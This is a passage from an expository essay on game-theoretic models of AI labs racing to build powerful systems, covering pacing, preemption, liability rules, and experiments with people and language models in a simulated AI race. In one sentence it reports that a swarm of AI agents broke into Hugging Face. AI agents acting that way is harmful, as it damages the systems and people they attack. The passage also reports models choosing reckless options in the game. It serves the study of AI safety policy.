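A lab that came second today would still have customers to serve, and its managers would presumably rather lose than die. Armstrong and colleagues' harshest case, with e = 1, leaves out both reasons for caution, so its 80 percent risk for five teams is probably too high even if the model's other assumptions hold. But as long as each lab adds a risk of its own, another frontier lab is still more likely to raise the total risk than to lower it. A merger of two labs is more likely to help than to hurt, unless the merged lab is as careless as the worse of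 the two or catches up with a leader whose lead would otherwise have let it be careful.

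## What changes when rivals can watch and respond

In a static contest, labs choose their effort once and simultaneously, so they cannot respond to a rival. They also cannot hold back for a while to see whether a rival does the same, study a dangerous system before using it, or stop and start again. The model can represent a pause only as low effort for the whole race.

### Patent races and discouraged laggards

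Economists' models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, moved from a single decision to repeated ones. In Loury's 1979 model, each firm chooses its investment once. Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms see each other's progress and respond to it. The literature review in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how models of the second kind can show firms leapfrogging each other and laggards becoming discouraged.

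A best-of-three version of Tullock's contest shows why a laggard might give up. Two rivals compete at r = 1, and the first to win two rounds gets a prize of 100. If each has won a round, the last is an ordinary contest in which each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. If one rival has won the first round, it gets 100 by winning the second and still has a deciding round worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard can only win a place in the deciding round, so it has 25 at stake. The leader spends about 14 and the laggard less than 5, and the leader wins the round three times in four. Together they spend about 19, compared with 50 in a deciding round.

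Discouragement mostly saves money in a patent race, but in a race with a shared hazard it could also save lives, because a leader with nobody close behind has less reason to hurry.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, who also wrote *Racing to Ruin*, models two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and public institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g that is less than 1.

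A disaster can't happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard may grow with how far past the threshold the firm is. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because the systems that crossed the threshold still exist. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and does them no other harm.

Until then, a firm with capability A_i, facing a rival with capability A_j, earns profit at the rate

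e^(αA_i − βA_j)

Each rival's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate β with the other's progress, so both gain if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, which is harmless because only the leader's capability creates danger. The leader chooses a point to stop and wait for the follower.

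To see when each strategy can last, suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold and the firms are level on it. If both slow from full speed to g, each gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but gets back (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too. Both are better off pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A leader whose rival keeps racing gets nothing back. It gains by slowing alone only if

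λ > (1 − g)α

In this example, α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent a year, g is one half, and firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The two cutoffs are then 10 and 20 percent a year. The table gives each firm's value in years of its current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
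| 15% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing |

At 5 percent, either firm can abandon a joint slowdown and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever the other does next, so the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. At 25 percent, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. At 15 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects from the other.

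That resembles the coordination game in RAND's two-country model, but here a firm can test its rival before committing itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of the threshold until its rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing too and is only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed. If the rival paces, the leader is about 7 percent better off. The test is worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will reciprocate. With a lead five times as long, the leader would do better to keep racing than to slow at once, even if it were certain the rival would cooperate, because slowing would mean giving up too much.

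The threat of a renewed race can also sustain an agreement. Both firms pace until one starts racing, and then both race permanently. That threat is credible in the middle range of hazards because racing is also an equilibrium there.

Pacing also has to start early enough. In the 15 percent example, two tied firms will keep racing if they are already more than about eight months of full-speed progress past the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would take over 15 months, during which the danger would continue and profits would not grow.

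The cutoffs for real labs depend on how fast profits grow. If a year of racing triples a lab's profit, α is about 1.1, and at g = ½ the hazard has to exceed 55 percent a year, equivalent to a 42 percent chance of disaster within twelve months, before the leader would slow down on its own. The cutoff is this high partly because firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier.

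### Safety research, patience and secrecy

Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model. If g rises from one half to three quarters, the cutoffs in the example fall from 10 and 20 percent to 5 and 10 percent, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. But safety research alone can't remove the racing equilibrium if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, because when the threshold moves nearly as fast as the firms can, racers stay close to it for a long time and run little risk.

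Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because the greatest danger comes late in a race and an impatient firm gives it little weight. When the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag, when the firm deploys a model it has been using internally. A firm that secretly returns to full speed then builds a lead before anyone can respond, and keeps it. In the example, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to four years if the hazard is 15 percent a year, but only eight months if it is 11 percent. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any lag. If every rate in the example were three times as high, as it might be in a fast-growing industry, the tolerable lags would be a third as long.

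This is a reason to place outsiders in the labs, such as the evaluator METR, which Fudenberg and Koh mention. It also conflicts with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing each other's capabilities never made teams safer. Those teams could use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas here a firm can use it to punish a rival that cheats.

### Deploying at a loss

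A player can punish a rival only if the game has a later stage. Tan models a race that ends when one player deploys AGI. In this preemption game, each player may deploy at any moment, and the main reason to deploy early is fear that the other will.

AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it turns out safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If not, both suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. The leader and the follower therefore expect

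leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Setting the two equal cancels the ruin term, so a player prefers to lead once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Leading actually pays only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which takes a V of at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The suicide region, where players deploy at an expected loss, lies between these two values. Let I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 100 and S = 0. Players want to lead once V passes 12.5, but leading is profitable only above 37.5. At V = 20 the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. If D were 1,000, they would expect −194 and −200. Leading would still be better by 6, and the upper end of the region would rise from 37.5 to 262.5.

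However, this comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, a player at V = 20 and D = 100 should deploy only if it thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to deploy if it waits. At D = 1,000 it needs to be 97 percent sure. So the size of the catastrophe does deter a player who has some hope that the rival will wait. Tan applies this kind of deterrence to nuclear stand-offs, where waiting means survival, but not to a race already under way.

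Tan shows that ruin no longer cancels when a player thinks that it and its rival are not equally safe. With D = 100, a player that puts its own π at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7 would deploy first even if AGI were worthless, to stop the rival from doing it. In this case a larger D makes the race worse. If the player instead puts the rival's π at 0.9, it waits until V reaches 25, and at D = 1,000 it waits until V reaches 137.5. The risk of catastrophe therefore deters a player that thinks itself the more dangerous one, but such players are probably uncommon.

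Tan proposes a liability rule that would deliberately break the symmetry. A developer would post collateral and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the collateral must be twice the cost of ruin, or 200, to make players wait until deployment benefits them jointly, which in the example means V = 62.5. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. However, the calculation applies the forfeit only when the AGI proves unsafe, which happens one time in five. If developers always lost the collateral for deploying without a certificate, they would need to post only 40.

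Finally, the suicide region depends on S, which Tan takes to be about zero because the first AGI would dominate in every domain. At S = 0.25, players want to lead above 25, but leading is worthwhile only above 50. At S = 0.4 the region disappears. The evidence on how closely followers trail today suggests that S is well above zero in the market for AI models. S could fall after AGI if having a lead makes it easier to extend, in which case Tan's assumption is better.

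Tan also differs from Fudenberg and Koh on what happens when rivals can watch each other. Tan expects verification to calm the early part of a race, since a leader that can see nobody is close has time to be careful. Near the end, though, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. This late rush can happen only if the race has a finish line.

### When waiting teaches you something

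In Tan's model, more time makes AGI safer, but players don't choose between a risky version now and a safer one later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, includes that choice. Two states each have a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state wins without risk.

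A disaster costs both states 1, and losing costs e, the enmity between them, which is less than 1. Suppose the states are level at knowledge 2 and both plan to wait for level 3. Each has an even chance of losing, so each expects −e/2. If one of them uses the weaker version now, it has a chance δ of causing a disaster and a chance σ that nothing happens and the race goes on. That pays if

e(1 − σ) > 2δ

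With σ at one half and δ at 5 percent, states wait if e is below 0.2 and gamble if it is higher. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

A state stuck at level 1 is worse off because it has no older, better-understood version to fall back on, so anything it deploys carries the full risk. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, this laggard holds back until it catches up, as in a patent race. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it gambles. Stafford and colleagues find that the race is then more dangerous with a gap than with a tie, since a laggard that catches up can get the same performance at lower risk. Discouragement makes everyone safer only when the laggard is too far behind to think a gamble worthwhile.

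They also find that partial progress on safety can backfire. In one of their examples, with e = 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version, whether they are ahead, behind or level, if the chance that it causes a disaster each time a state uses it is above about 20 percent. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both use it throughout. Research that cut the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore move the race from its most careful equilibrium to its least careful one. Further improvements would lower the overall risk.

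This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that faster safety progress favours restraint. The results differ because they involve different kinds of progress. If the safety threshold moves faster, a firm can grow more while staying safe, so it loses less by waiting. A safer version of today's most powerful system instead reduces the risk of not waiting. AI safety research probably does some of both.

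### The calls to pace the frontier

One case for these models to explain comes from the weekend of 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that it was unclear how far they would go.

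One-shot models of a race among labs predict the endorsements of a binding rule and little else. Labs that would gain from such a rule should ask for one and keep racing until they get it. Tan goes further and predicts that even a "warning shot", a disaster short of ruin, won't slow the race, because the winner still takes the whole prize.

In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown can start without a rule. The leader has to slow down first, in a way its rival can check, and the rival has to slow down too once it has caught up. Amodei's plan partly follows this pattern. In the first step, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally, outside evaluators get the same access as employees, so a rival could learn of cheating sooner. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

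Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was the one winning it. That is no objection in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's speed creates danger. But the leader in their model lets the follower catch up, while Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. A slowdown that preserved the ranking would give the followers less reason to join.

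Anthropic has since acted on a small scale. METR's evaluators started work there in the autumn. On 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. It had also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The law Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits on this kind of self-improvement, starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

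If a lab released a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 33 to 49 percent. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The Straits Times reported that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and a two-week wait does little to offset that speedup.

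The delayed training run is weak evidence against the simplest one-shot prediction, that no lab gives up time on its own. It is weak because a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' static race also uses its lead for safety. The dynamic account would gain support if a rival adopted a waiting period and Anthropic then lengthened its own. Amodei has said that the 14 days may grow, but the announcement is too recent for a rival's response to have appeared.

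Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. Even if the point of no return were six model generations away and nothing happened during each wait, the waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Whether labs should stop unilaterally and raise awareness is currently debated.

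In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops for good while its rival keeps racing delays the frontier by exactly the length of its lead, because the rival takes that long to catch up and then keeps going. A lab three months ahead would delay the frontier by three months, not much more than Häggström's 84 days. To delay it longer, the lab would have to change what the rival does.

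## How people and language models play race games

Every prediction so far assumes that rivals play an equilibrium. Economists have tested this assumption since the 1980s by having volunteers compete for small sums of money. Two experiments from 2026 test it in a game about AI, one with human players and the other with language models.

### People spend too much

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that participants in 30 laboratory experiments on Tullock's contest at r = 1 spent on average 72 percent more than the equilibrium amount. In a later experiment, almost 80 percent of participants spent more than the equilibrium amount.

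Spending 72 percent more than predicted uses up most or all of rivals' expected gain. Two rivals for a prize of 100 would each spend 43 instead of 25 and expect to gain 7 instead of 25. Three rivals would each spend about 38 for a one-in-three chance of winning, so they would lose about 5 on average. In earlier analyses of the 30 experiments revisited in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Modak Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), the excess also seems to grow with the number of contestants. In rank-order tournaments, however, average effort is usually close to the prediction.

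Economists have several explanations for the excess spending. One is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta found that participants who spent money competing for a prize worth nothing also spent more when the prize had value. Other explanations are mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than the other players.

For AI, it matters whether people overspend because they enjoy winning or because they want to beat their rival. In a two-person contest for 100, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 to explain the excess. If that value stays fixed as the prize grows, it is negligible next to a prize of billions. But someone who counts each dollar the rival ends up with as a loss of 72 cents will spend 72 percent more whatever the size of the prize. Governments that see each other as adversaries may well think this way.

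The theory does better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. Sheremeta finds that people spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more. Total spending rises with the number of rivals, and weaker players spend less against stronger ones. In races with several stages, effort falls as one player gets further ahead, as it does in the best-of-three contest described earlier.

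Individuals still vary a great deal. In the two-stage contest in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), average spending was about the same under every feedback rule, as theory predicts. But about 10 percent of the time, participants bid more in total than the prize was worth, which never happens in equilibrium. Some overbidders may have kept bidding because they had already spent money in the first stage. Bids of zero were also unexpectedly common, a sign that other participants had given up.

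### They sabotage less than predicted

Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, put students in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, players first decided whether to sabotage each of the other two, then saw everyone's costs and chose their efforts. Sabotage by both rivals raised a victim's cost of effort by 40 percent. Harbring and colleagues call the contest logit-form, but the odds follow Tullock's ratio form with r = 1, not the difference form. Winning a round paid about 83 euro cents more than losing it.

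Sabotaging each rival cost only half a percent of the prize spread, and in equilibrium everyone sabotages everyone else. In a group of equals, each player would still win a third of the time but would end up slightly poorer than if nobody had used sabotage.

Only half of the groups could see who had sabotaged whom. The table shows how often players used an opportunity for sabotage.

| Group | Predicted | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
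|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal players | 100% | 48% | 54% |
| Two strong players, one weak | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| One strong player, two weak | 100% | 63% | 53% |

Players used much less sabotage than predicted in every group. Revealing the saboteur reduced sabotage further in the unequal groups, although the evidence for the last row is weak. Sabotage rose among equals, but this may be chance. Effort was higher than predicted. In groups of equals with hidden saboteurs, it averaged 123, while the predictions were 79 if everyone uses sabotage and 111 if nobody does.

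When there was one strong player, the weak players sabotaged it 74 percent of the time if they could do so secretly. When there were two, the weak player sabotaged each of them 50 percent of the time, perhaps because winning seemed hopeless.

Players who could identify a saboteur tended to retaliate in the next round, while those who couldn't sometimes punished everyone. In groups with two strong players, a strong player sabotaged by one rival attacked both rivals 46 percent of the time if it didn't know which was responsible, and 21 percent of the time if it did. Labs that couldn't trace an attack might also retaliate against innocent rivals, though in a contest between only two states, each would have an obvious suspect.

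The design may partly explain the restraint. Groups stayed together for all 30 rounds, which gives players a reason to hold back. Sabotage did rise over the first ten rounds. Players also had tables showing exactly what sabotage would do, which someone attacking a real AI project would not have.

### An AI race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earns more immediately. Each player earns 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6.

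The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine rounds. When the race ends, the company that has gone furthest gets a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied companies split it. But the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faces no setback and keeps its earnings from the rounds.

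The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best to match the other, as in RAND's coordination game. Fernández Domingos and Han then add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies available, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy.

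Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment, and they didn't respond to risk in this way. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

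The difference between the 10 percent group and the others is statistically significant, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and its members were a different mix of people. About 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After they controlled for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer significant.

The clearest other pattern in the data is that people respond to their rival's last move. For a player who has just chosen Safe in a level race and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, the chance of choosing Unsafe rises to about 65 percent if the rival has just chosen Unsafe. However, this may partly reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. When the analysis allows for such differences between pairs, the figure is 57 percent and the effect falls just short of statistical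 significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players have just chosen Safe, one who is a full step behind is more likely to choose Unsafe (about 57 percent, by the same measure) than one who is a step ahead (43 percent). This difference is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who have just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are slightly higher for those who are ahead. Players also get ahead partly by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

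### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game against copies of themselves. The table compares how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The last row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, in which players imitate whoever earns more.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
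|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Theoretical model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models, like people, hardly responded to it. Pham and colleagues also tested two Claude models, which chose Unsafe less often than people did over the first five rounds (22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5). Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was higher, which in each case is the choice that earns two identical players the most. But a model that avoids Unsafe against a copy of itself might choose it against a different rival.

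GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the averages don't show how differently people play. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 sequences of play into eleven common patterns, leaving some unclassified. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Opus 5's fell into two. A simulation in which every lab is played by the same language model would therefore miss unusually reckless or careful players, and in a model like Polborn's, the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone.

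Prompts also influenced the models far more than personality influenced people. Models chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often when the prompt described the company's executive as most willing to take risks, on a six-level scale, than when it described the executive as least willing. Groups of people with different measured attitudes to risk all chose Unsafe between 49 and 62 percent of the time on average. Anyone simulating an AI race with these models could get very different results by changing one sentence of the prompt.

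It is also unclear how well the models in the table understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. They didn't report the same test for those models.

They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changes the payoffs. When everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 a round in a five-player race.

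### What an experiment closer to AI would need

The most important change would be to make everyone share a setback. Now, a player can avoid all danger by coming second. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who starts with Safe and then copies a rival that always chooses Unsafe will finish half a step behind and earn 16.6 on average, more than the winner's 11.8. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the follower would expect only 1.7 and would do better to choose Unsafe from the start, which would earn 6.8 on average. Mutual recklessness and mutual restraint would then both be equilibria, and neither 2026 experiment shows which one people would settle on.

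The setback would also have to be more severe. Participants could lose their earnings from the race but kept a £2 participation fee, so a setback was more like bankruptcy than death. Experimenters could put the fee at risk too, or add harm to outsiders by having a setback destroy a donation to charity.

Participants also knew the maximum risk and saw their rival's last move and accumulated risk in every round. AI labs know much less. An experiment could give players conflicting estimates of the risk and show them their rival's moves only after a delay, which would test Fudenberg and Koh's claim that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

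Every participant in the 2026 experiment had a rival. The experiment would need a control group of people who play alone to show that competition causes the risk-taking. Some participants could also play against a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random, to test whether people copy recklessness.

Even then, students or online volunteers would be standing in for executives who answer to boards, investors and governments. Spending in contest experiments has been far from the equilibrium, so such an experiment would be a poor guide to how reckless labs are. It could be more useful for comparing remedies, such as inspections, binding promises or a chance to talk before the race begins.
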